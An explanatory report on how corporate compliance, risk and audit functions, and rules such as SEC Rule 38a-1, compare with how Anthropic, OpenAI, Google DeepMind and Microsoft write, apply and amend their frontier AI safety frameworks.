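# Independent Compliance and Audit Functions in Corporate Governance as Templates for AI Developers

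## Control functions in companies and why their independence matters

A control function is a unit that checks or challenges a company's business but takes no part in running it. The usual examples are compliance, risk management and internal audit. Banks, investment funds and listed companies have such units, and law or custom gives them some independence from the executives whose work they examine. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) describes in detail how that independence should work in banks. The committee is an international body of bank supervisors, and national authorities adapt its guidance to their own law.

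These units exist because top executives at most companies have a conflict of interest. They earn more when the company grows, and they also decide whether a particular way of growing is safe or lawful. The gains usually come before any losses. A bank collects interest on a risky loan this year and takes the loss, if there is one, several years later, perhaps under different managers. The Basel Committee therefore advises banks to defer much of the pay of staff who take large risks until the outcomes are clearer, and to keep the right to claw some of it back. Deferred pay reduces the conflict, but the executives who stand to gain still make the decision. It also does little about losses that fall on outsiders such as depositors, other banks and the wider economy.

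The same conflict arises at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Releasing a model brings in revenue, and the people who decide on the release also judge whether the model is safe enough. In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so public shareholders may soon add to the pressure for growth.

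### The corporate bodies and who answers to whom

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which supervises management. Some directors are also executives. An independent director has no management job or other tie that would interfere with objective judgement. Some countries have a separate supervisory board that excludes executives, but the logic is much the same. The board does some of its work through committees, though the full board normally remains responsible for what they do. In its principles of corporate governance, which cover companies of every kind, the OECD advises boards to give independent directors the tasks where conflicts of interest are likely, such as financial reporting and executive pay.

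| Body | What it does | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Supervises management; chooses and, if need be, replaces the chief executive | The company and its shareholders |
| Board committees (audit, risk, pay) | Oversee one subject in more depth | The full board |
| Management | Runs the company from day to day and owns the risks it takes | The board |
| Compliance, under a chief compliance officer (CCO) | Monitors whether the company follows the law and its own policies | Senior management and, as appropriate, the board |
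| Risk management, under a chief risk officer (CRO) | Measures risks separately from those who take them | The board or its risk committee |
| Internal audit | Tests whether controls work, including those of compliance and risk management | The board or its audit committee |
| Outside auditor | An accounting firm that examines the financial statements | The audit committee, or in some countries the shareholders who appoint it |

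The right-hand column gives the Basel Committee's preferred arrangement for banks. Actual reporting lines, meaning who an officer answers to, are often more complicated. A compliance officer may take daily instructions from one executive, have their bonus set by another, and depend on the board only for protection against dismissal.

Outside directors know less about a company than its managers do, and they get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to supervise. The OECD therefore suggests giving these directors access to the internal auditor and the head of risk management. That access does little to help the board if both people depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

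Boards also vary in their independence. The OECD points out that a controlling shareholder can in effect choose the directors and, through them, the management. This matters at companies whose founders keep control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of shares.

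### Five powers over a rule

How much a checker can achieve also depends on who controls the rule. Authority over a rule consists of five powers: writing it, interpreting it, applying it to a case, checking that someone applied it properly, and amending it. For example, a bank holds few of these powers over the American limit on how much it may lend to one borrower.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lending Limits* (1995), in its current form, caps a national bank's loans to one borrower at 15 percent of the bank's capital and surplus, roughly its cushion against losses. The bank may lend a further 10 percent if readily saleable collateral fully secures the extra amount. A bank with $1 billion of capital and surplus can thus lend one customer $150 million unsecured, or $250 million if such collateral fully secures the last $100 million.

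Congress and a federal agency wrote this rule. A notice in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, traces the limit to the Currency Act of 1863. In 1982 Congress raised the limit from 10 to 15 percent and expressly authorised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to issue the detailed regulations.

Even a rule built on a percentage requires interpretation, because someone has to decide what counts as one borrower. Suppose the same bank has lent $100 million, unsecured, to each of two building firms with a common owner. The loans are well inside the limit if the firms count as two borrowers, but if they count as one, that borrower owes $200 million and the bank has broken the law. The regulation combines the loans if either firm gets at least half of its yearly receipts from dealings with the other, or spends at least half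 of its outlays on them. If the share were 40 percent, the bank could argue that the firms are separate, but the supervising agency could still find, on the facts of the transactions, that they form a common enterprise, and its finding would prevail over the bank's view.

The bank's own staff calculate the limit from capital figures that the bank reports to its regulators every quarter, and a loan officer or credit committee decides whether the next loan fits under it. Compliance staff monitor the loans, internal auditors test whether the monitoring works, and government examiners review the bank from outside.

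A bank that finds the limit too tight cannot change it and must ask for relief. Well-capitalised banks with good examination ratings can apply to lend somewhat more on certain home, small-business and farm loans. A majority of the bank's directors must back the application by resolution, and the supervisory office must approve it and can later withdraw the permission. In an emergency, the agency can also grant a temporary higher limit in writing.

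The board also works with management and the CRO to set the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take. The CRO then translates that into numerical limits. Unlike the lending limit, which is an external standard set by a body the bank does not control, these limits are self-written rules that the bank can change.

### The parts of independence

Companies can grant some parts of independence and withhold others, so it says little to call an officer "independent" without saying in what respect.

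An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at will has to weigh every objection against the risk of losing the job. The Basel Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve any appointment or removal of the chief risk officer, and wants the bank to disclose a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. For the head of internal audit, it wants the board or audit committee to make the selection itself. This is a stronger safeguard, because a board that only approves a candidate is usually choosing from management's list.

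Control staff with secure appointments can still lose their independence through the way they are paid. For example, a risk manager whose bonus rises with the trading desk's profits has a stake in the trades. The Basel Committee therefore calls for setting the pay of control staff separately from the business they oversee and judging them mainly on their own objectives. Internal auditors also examine the risk and compliance departments, so the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) separates auditors' pay from those departments as well. These measures do not remove the interest that any employee with shares has in the company's overall growth.

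An officer can have access to information without access to the board, or the reverse. The Basel Committee says internal auditors at banks should be able to see any record, including the minutes of every decision-making body. That is of limited use if their report has to pass through the executives it criticises, so the Committee also wants audit reports to reach the board without interference and the CRO to be able to meet directors with no executives present. If senior managers and the risk department disagree significantly about how much risk the bank is running, and the risk department has not told the board, the head of internal audit should tell the board.

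Fewer control functions have the authority to stop a decision. Risk managers at a bank may in some cases direct the business to reduce a risk, and a bank without adequate risk processes for a new product should delay it. Internal auditors mostly find and report problems, and management is responsible for fixing them. Auditors should not design the controls they test, because they would later be assessing their own work. For the same reason, some banks let the CRO veto loans but not approve them, since a CRO who votes for a loan on the credit committee will find it awkward to criticise that loan later.

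The remaining part of independence is that someone else sets the standard, which depends more on the rule than on the officer. A compliance officer may work on both the federal lending limit and the bank's own code of conduct, with the same salary, access and protection from dismissal. Management can change the code if the board agrees, but it cannot change the lending limit.

Even a full set of these protections does not guarantee good judgement. The internal audit profession distinguishes independence, which is freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work, from objectivity, which is a state of mind. A company or a regulator can write down formal safeguards, but an auditor who has all of them can still grow too comfortable with familiar colleagues or routine tasks, so the Basel Committee recommends rotating audit staff where practicable.

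### Safety frameworks as self-written rules

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, counted twelve companies with one in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks use thresholds. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for it and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for updating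 the policy.

Under a tax law, the taxpayer applies the rule by filling in the return, while a legislature sets the rates and a court settles disputes about what the words mean. Similarly, a company prepares its accounts under standards that a separate body wrote, and an outside firm audits the result. Where no law intervenes, a safety framework leaves all five powers with the developer. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

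Interpretation matters more here than in the lending case, because "significantly help" has no numerical threshold like half of a firm's receipts and no agency is in place to overrule the developer's reading. Checking was also limited at the end of 2025. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) looked at assurance, which means evidence-backed statements, by someone other than those responsible, that controls are adequate and working. They found that outside evaluators tested particular model capabilities and safeguards, but saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about whether developers complied with their own frameworks.

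Developers' frameworks differ most from the lending limit in how they can be amended. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. The count does not show whether the changes tightened or loosened the policy, and there is a decent case for frequent revision. Gomez and colleagues describe standards and evaluation methods in the field as nascent, and major model releases as coming about every 110 days. A legislature that had set detailed thresholds in 2023 might well have chosen the wrong ones. Regulators have defined bank capital and banks already report it, but there is no agreed measure of how much a model helps a would-be weapon maker. Developers wrote their own rules partly because no one else had written any. Still, if an officer objects that a release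 would breach the framework, the company can change the framework before the release.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The bill lists topics the framework must address, but each developer still drafts its own text.

AI developers could borrow from four corporate designs: the protected compliance officer, the three lines model (which separates risk-taking, challenge and internal audit), the audit committee that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires of listed American companies, and the bank chief risk officer. All four developed in companies that must also obey rules they did not write. Which parts of each design would serve the same purpose at a frontier developer as at a bank or a listed company, and which parts fail when the company can rewrite the rule that its own officers are checking?

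## Who writes, applies and amends safety policies at AI developers

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), is the easiest to analyze because it assigns most of the five powers to particular posts. The company describes the policy, which reached version 3.4 on July 8, as voluntary. The most important people under it are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for implementing it.

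### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic committed to having a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under version 3.4, the RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and checks whether there is enough money and staff to carry the policy out. The RSO also interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear, proposes changes to it, and receives reports of possible violations.

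The RSO approves a release, interprets the rule that governs it, and may later receive a complaint about it. A bank would divide these jobs, for the same reason that some banks do not let the chief risk officer approve loans. Combining them makes the RSO more like an executive who runs the policy than a control function that checks it. One advantage over the usual compliance post is that a release needs the RSO's approval, not just the RSO's advice. It is unclear how much this would help in a dispute, since the policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO.

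Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as RSO in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. He therefore both helps lead the research that produces the models and approves their release. Like each of the other co-founders, he owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to the company filing reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic (2026) priced those shares at $83 on November 18, the day before trading was due to begin on Nasdaq, which puts his holding at roughly $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but the remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion. A holding of that size is hard to reconcile with the Basel Committee's advice to keep the pay of control staff separate from the business they oversee.

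On the other hand, a founder can probably say no to a chief executive more easily than a hired officer can. A successor from outside would not have that advantage. The RSP has no rules on who appoints the RSO, sets the RSO's pay or may remove the RSO.

### From risk assessment to release

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that only its staff use. The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO review the draft and this feedback, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment to allow based on it. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust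 (LTBT), the body of financially disinterested trustees that can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Ordinarily, the directors and trustees do not vote on the decision before management makes it.

Both Anthropic's board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report when a comparison with competitors, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to move forward. For example, Anthropic's experts might conclude that the industry's models, including its own, make a catastrophe considerably more likely, but that withdrawing Anthropic's models would change little because rivals sell similar ones. If the company also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

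The extra approval is well placed, because every developer can make the same argument at the same time, each regarding its own contribution as small while the total risk keeps growing. But the policy does not assign the board to judge whether the comparison played a "major role". Interpretation is one of the RSO's duties, so the two people whose decision would need outside approval are also the first to decide whether that approval is needed. The directors receive the report in any case and could object.

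Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it determines that a new public model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report then covers how the company decided to use such internal models and whether those decisions still appear reasonable.

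Anthropic itself also determines when the most demanding parts of its policy apply. It will treat one threshold, for AI that automates AI research, as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include such automation. Dramatic acceleration means two years of progress in one. If the resources and efficiency behind AI models would normally improve ninefold in a year, the threshold would be about an 81-fold improvement in a year (nine times nine).

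The test is less precise than its arithmetic makes it look. Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. It must also decide whether automation or something else, such as more staff and computing power, explains the difference. In February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. The company conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like.

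Anthropic does not always seem to read the policy in its own commercial favour. In November it announced that it had activated part of the RSP shortly before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting. The timing suggests that the share price was not the company's only concern.

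### Reports of broken rules

Staff who suspect a breach can report it, anonymously or under their own names, to a choice of recipients including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds, document the case and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

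Every quarter the board receives an update on these reports, including the ones that investigators could not substantiate. If unsubstantiated reports were left out, management could keep a complaint from the directors by finding it groundless. When a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may choose to tell the public.

The RSP's procedure for complaints about the RSO has gaps. It does not require the director who receives a complaint to be independent of management. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. The RSP also has no matching procedure for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the main decisions with the RSO. A separate policy on reporting noncompliance, which Anthropic updated in early 2026, expands the reporting channels and lets employees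 ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Anthropic reviews its own implementation of its Responsible Scaling Policy. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this review does not assess whether its decisions were sound.

Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had breached its own safety policy during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated the model. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval to six months in the new version of the policy.

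The three-day delay was trivial, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests, as Anthropic argued. But Anthropic itself identified the breach, judged how serious it was and relaxed the rule it had broken, whereas a bank that files a quarterly report late cannot change how often it has to report.

### How Anthropic changes the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the company's safety policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. Outsiders have no set period to comment before an amendment takes effect.

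Read literally, this procedure needs both proposers, so an RSO who objected to weakening a safeguard could block the change by refusing to propose it. The RSO could do so only while in the post, and the policy does not protect the RSO from removal. The LTBT can advise against an amendment but cannot veto it. It has stronger rights elsewhere in the policy. Since April it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer.

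Anthropic can also be stricter than its policy without amending it. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describing the company's measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the company's share-offering document to mean that it would not slow down alone. The pause is a real restraint on a company that earns its money from models, but management imposed it at its own discretion. Ending it is also a matter of discretion, because version 3.4 of the RSP has no procedure for ending a voluntary pause.

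### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Because the board approves amendments, the people who choose the directors indirectly influence the policy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how five classes of stock divide that choice between the company's trustees and its founders.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
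| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of directors whom the LTBT does not choose |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

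Only Classes A and N entitle holders to a share of the company's profits and value, so the trustees have no financial interest in how they vote. Public shareholders do have money at stake, but the founders can outvote them whenever the founders agree among themselves. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their single share follows the split among the public's votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

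The LTBT began with less power than it has now. In the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the trustees chose one of five directors, and this was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), so a majority means at least four. The founders' 50.1 percent does not count in electing those directors. On paper, Anthropic therefore has a board majority that its founders did not choose, which most founder-controlled companies lack. The trustees can remove a director who votes for an amendment they dislike, though by then the amendment may be in force.

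Mowshowitz concluded from the full share-offering document that founders and employees acting together can still overrule the LTBT. He also regards it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its members' backgrounds partly support that description. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The trustees can tell whether a company is dealing with them honestly, but they would need expert help to dispute a finding that a model falls just short of a threshold. Their right to demand an outside review gives them one way to get that help.

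The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no financial interest in the company while in office, but his move shows that they can take a senior job there afterwards. This one case is not evidence that the prospect of such a job has influenced anyone's judgement.

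Because the founders hold most of the general votes, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Controlled companies can be exempt from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves more of the powers with management. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards, examines the test results and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

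Amendments at OpenAI follow the same process. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and management decides. Management's decision stands unless the board reverses it, whereas at Anthropic an amendment needs the board's approval. The two companies also differ on competitors. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the change, but not board approval.

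The stronger check at OpenAI is the board-level Safety and Security Committee, which sits outside the framework. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business, and its chair is the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Its chair may not sit on the board of the business.

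A committee that can stop a release without showing that the framework was breached keeps that power even if management amends the framework. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used this power to hold back a release, citing the confidentiality of its work.

The OpenAI staff who supply the evidence have changed often. Aleksander Madry, the first head of the preparedness team, moved to other work in July 2024. OpenAI was advertising for a new head in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. That month it also disbanded a separate team, mission alignment, and gave its leader another role. This turnover does not change who decides under the framework, but decision-makers may have to rely on people who have had little time to learn how earlier judgements were made.

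### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind applies its safety policy through committees of its own executives and experts. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists three bodies that might approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. The company has said that Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, leads the AGI Safety Council. That council also periodically reviews how the company implements the framework, so it may review responses it approved itself.

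Under the next version, from September 2025, a model that has reached such a capability can go on general release only after the "appropriate" governance function finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An outsider cannot tell from this wording which committee would make a particular decision, or what would happen if two committees disagreed.

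Microsoft's arrangements look more like those of a bank. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model after receiving an assessment and a recommendation. The chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the company's practices before it adopts them. Microsoft also applies its ordinary corporate controls to the framework, including internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors who already report to a board on other subjects could test whether staff followed the framework, so the company would not need to create a new post.

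### The five powers compared

The table gives the arrangements in the framework version named for each developer. "Not disclosed" means the framework does not identify who holds the power.

| Developer and version | Writing | Interpreting | Applying | Checking | Amending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company | The RSO | The chief executive and the RSO; also the board and LTBT if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Staff reports, internal review and a roughly yearly outside review of procedure | The board, in consultation with the LTBT, on a proposal from the chief executive and the RSO |
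| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company | Not disclosed as a separate power | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The Safety and Security Committee, which can also halt a release | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company | Not disclosed | An internal governance function | The AGI Safety Council, according to the February 2025 version | Not disclosed |
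| Microsoft, February 2025 | The company | Not disclosed | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | The company, after review by the chief responsible AI officer |

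## Compliance officers: appointment, pay and protection from dismissal

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 38a-1 in December 2003. The rule governs how an investment fund's chief compliance officer (CCO) is appointed, paid and removed, which Anthropic's policy leaves open for its Responsible Scaling Officer. It gives compliance officers the strongest protection in American law.

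### Rule 38a-1 for investment funds

A fund pools investors' money and usually has no employees. A separate company, the adviser, runs it for a fee, while the fund's board looks after the investors. In 2003 regulators found that some advisers had let certain clients profit at the other investors' expense. One method was market timing. Suppose an American fund holds Japanese shares, and its own shares are priced at $100 each, hours after the Tokyo market has closed. If news since then has made the fund's holdings worth $102 a share, a trader can buy at $100 and sell the next day at $102. The gain of roughly $2 comes from the investors who stayed in the fund.

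Compliance staff at some advisers had noticed such trading and reported it. According to the SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, which explains the rule, executives overruled them because the traders brought the adviser other business. The compliance staff may have had no access to the fund's directors, or may have felt unable to approach them once their own managers had decided.

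The rule requires the fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, to approve the CCO's appointment and pay. Directors who work for the adviser therefore cannot approve a candidate on their own. Control over pay matters because an adviser could punish an officer with a smaller bonus without dismissing them. The SEC told boards to treat bonuses as part of pay and to check that managers were not withholding a customary bonus or cost-of-living rise in retaliation for a report to the directors.

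Only the board can remove the CCO, again with a majority of the independent directors in favour. It can do so whenever it loses confidence in the officer, who is therefore protected from dismissal by the adviser but not by the board. This arrangement deliberately puts the officer's job at risk for hiding a problem, rather than for reporting one, as would happen if the officer answered to the adviser. The SEC thought an officer who hid a problem would also struggle to find another post, since a second fund's board would be unlikely to approve the appointment.

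The protection is incomplete because the CCO often works for the adviser and may also be the adviser's own CCO. Rule 38a-1 covers removal from the fund post, but the adviser may still control the officer's other job. The SEC considered requiring funds to employ their own CCOs but decided that this would make the officers less effective. A CCO outside the adviser would depend on information filtered by its senior managers instead of hearing directly from the trading desk, and managers would be unlikely to consult an outsider before making decisions.

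Every year the CCO must give the board a written report on how the fund's policies worked, any material changes to them, any further changes the CCO recommends, and every compliance problem the directors would reasonably need to know about. The SEC first proposed covering only problems that led to corrective action, but it dropped that limit because a fund could then keep a problem out of the report by doing nothing about it. The CCO must tell the board about serious problems without waiting for the annual report.

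The CCO must also meet the independent directors at least once a year without management present. A written report goes through drafts, and executives may see it before the board does, so a private meeting is a better place to report an uncooperative manager. Because the meeting is compulsory, holding it does not signal that something is wrong.

The rule, whose text FindLaw reproduces, also bars the staff and directors of the fund and its adviser from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the CCO. The fund must keep the annual reports for at least five years. SEC staff can read them, and the fund cannot withhold them as confidential legal advice.

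Rule 38a-1 is looser than Anthropic's policy in one respect. Anthropic's board approves every amendment, but a fund's board must approve only the original compliance policies, because the SEC feared that minor changes would overwhelm directors. However, the rule also requires a fund's policies to be reasonably designed to prevent violations of federal securities law. A fund that weakens its policies too far breaks this rule, which it cannot amend, even if no other violation follows.

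All these protections depend on the independent directors. The law requires them to make up at least 40 percent of a fund's board, and many common exemptions are available only to funds where they hold a majority. The SEC later tried to raise the share to 75 percent and require an independent chair, but a federal court struck down both requirements. The agency deleted them from its rulebook in August, according to Deloitte's *SEC Makes Technical Amendments to Investment-Company Governance Standards* (2026).

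### The weaker rule for investment advisers

On the same day, the SEC adopted Rule 206(4)-7 for the advisers themselves. It requires written policies, a yearly review and a CCO, who need only be someone the adviser supervises (FindLaw, *Compliance procedures and practices*). The rule does not require board approval, a private meeting or protection from removal. The SEC said that a CCO should have enough seniority and authority to make others follow the policies, and it expected many small firms to give the job to one of their principals.

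The SEC did not extend the protections for fund chief compliance officers (CCOs) to those at advisers because it saw no comparable governance problem there. Advisers do not have a separate board protecting investors from an outside manager. The owner of a small advisory firm can therefore be its CCO. This saves money and gives the role to someone with as much authority as anyone in the firm, but it also lets the person who gains most from a doubtful trade decide whether to allow it. Anthropic's choice of a co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer looks more like this arrangement than the one for funds, although Anthropic is a very large company and has a board.

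### Incentives at other companies

Neither rule covers most American companies. The government encourages them to have compliance programmes mainly by offering lighter treatment if an employee commits a crime. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a court multiplies a base fine, often the gain or loss from the crime, by a range that depends on the company's culpability score. A company with the starting score of five faces one to two times the base fine. An effective compliance programme takes off three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base fine. On a base fine of $50 million, the range falls from $50–100 million to $20–40 million.

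Under the Guidelines, companies should give compliance staff adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. Since 2010, a company has been able to earn the credit even if a senior executive took part in the crime. The conditions include that the head of compliance was required to report directly to the board and that the programme detected the offence.

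Courts have rarely granted this credit. Armour, Garrett and colleagues reported in *Board Compliance* (2018) that five companies received it between 1992 and 2012, none of them in the last four years of that period. Companies with good programmes probably settle with prosecutors before sentencing, often through an agreement that suspends the charges while the company carries out reforms. Prosecutors' criteria therefore matter more than the sentencing formula.

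The Justice Department publishes these criteria as a list of questions. The 2017 version included questions about whether compliance staff had a direct reporting line to anyone on the board, how often they met the directors and whether senior managers attended those meetings. *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update* (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024) identifies the September 2024 version as the fifth and latest general version. That version also covers whether the head of compliance has other roles in the company, and whether the company spends far more on technology to find business than on technology to detect misconduct. Both questions would be difficult to answer well for a developer whose safety officer leads research and whose safety staff compete with product teams for computing power.

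On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo requires no particular compliance structure. Prosecutors may give credit to a programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if it caught the problem early enough for the company to fix and report it. They will also consider whether a company's leaders understand the risks of AI. The memo concerns compliance with existing law, so breaking a voluntary safety framework would not by itself interest a prosecutor.

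The prospect of lighter punishment motivates a company only if it expects to be punished. In October, Tysen Duva, the head of the department's Criminal Division, urged boards to approve ample resources for compliance (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). The same month, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration had ended or reversed (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). The count mixes investigations, lawsuits and old settlements, so it does not measure the chance of prosecution, but a board deciding how much to spend on compliance could reasonably take it as a sign that the risk has fallen.

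Health care has more specific advice. In November 2023 the inspector general of the US health department, who investigates fraud against public health programmes, published general compliance guidance for the industry. The inspector general advised that the compliance officer should report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent access to the board, and should neither lead nor report to the legal or finance department. The guidance is voluntary, but the inspector general also negotiates settlements with health companies that break the law and can include similar terms in those settlements.

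### Oversight duties under Delaware law

Directors also have a legal reason to listen to compliance staff. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a 1996 case about the health company Caremark established that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal violations to their attention. They also must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders who sue on this ground usually lose, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor supervision.

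Shareholders have won some important early rulings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important legal risk in the business. In January 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers have oversight duties too, generally within their own area of responsibility. In that case, shareholders accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment.

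By the same reasoning, a safety officer at a Delaware company would have a duty to report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. A loyal but nervous officer could cite this duty as a good reason to speak up. The duty is less helpful when the warning is about a breach of the company's safety framework, because the Caremark cases mainly concern violations of law, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly. If no statute requires a company to follow its framework, a decision to release a model despite doubts could look more like a business risk than a violation of law.

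### Whether compliance should report to the general counsel

Compliance departments traditionally reported to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Critics argue that the two jobs conflict, because a general counsel defends the company against accusations and often has good reason to keep damaging facts confidential, while a compliance officer is supposed to find those facts and report them to people who can act on them. When the drug company Pfizer settled criminal and civil cases with the US government, the terms required its chief compliance officer to report to the chief executive instead of the general counsel.

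Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued for keeping the general counsel and chief compliance officer (CCO) together in *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer* (Corporate Counsel, 2010). Compliance covers many subjects, such as competition, employment, environmental and accounting rules, and the experts in each already work for the general counsel or the chief financial officer. An independent CCO would need a second set of experts or have to manage without them. Heineman wanted the CCO to run the process that connects these subjects, including training, risk assessment and the internal complaint system, and to report to both the general counsel and the chief financial officer.

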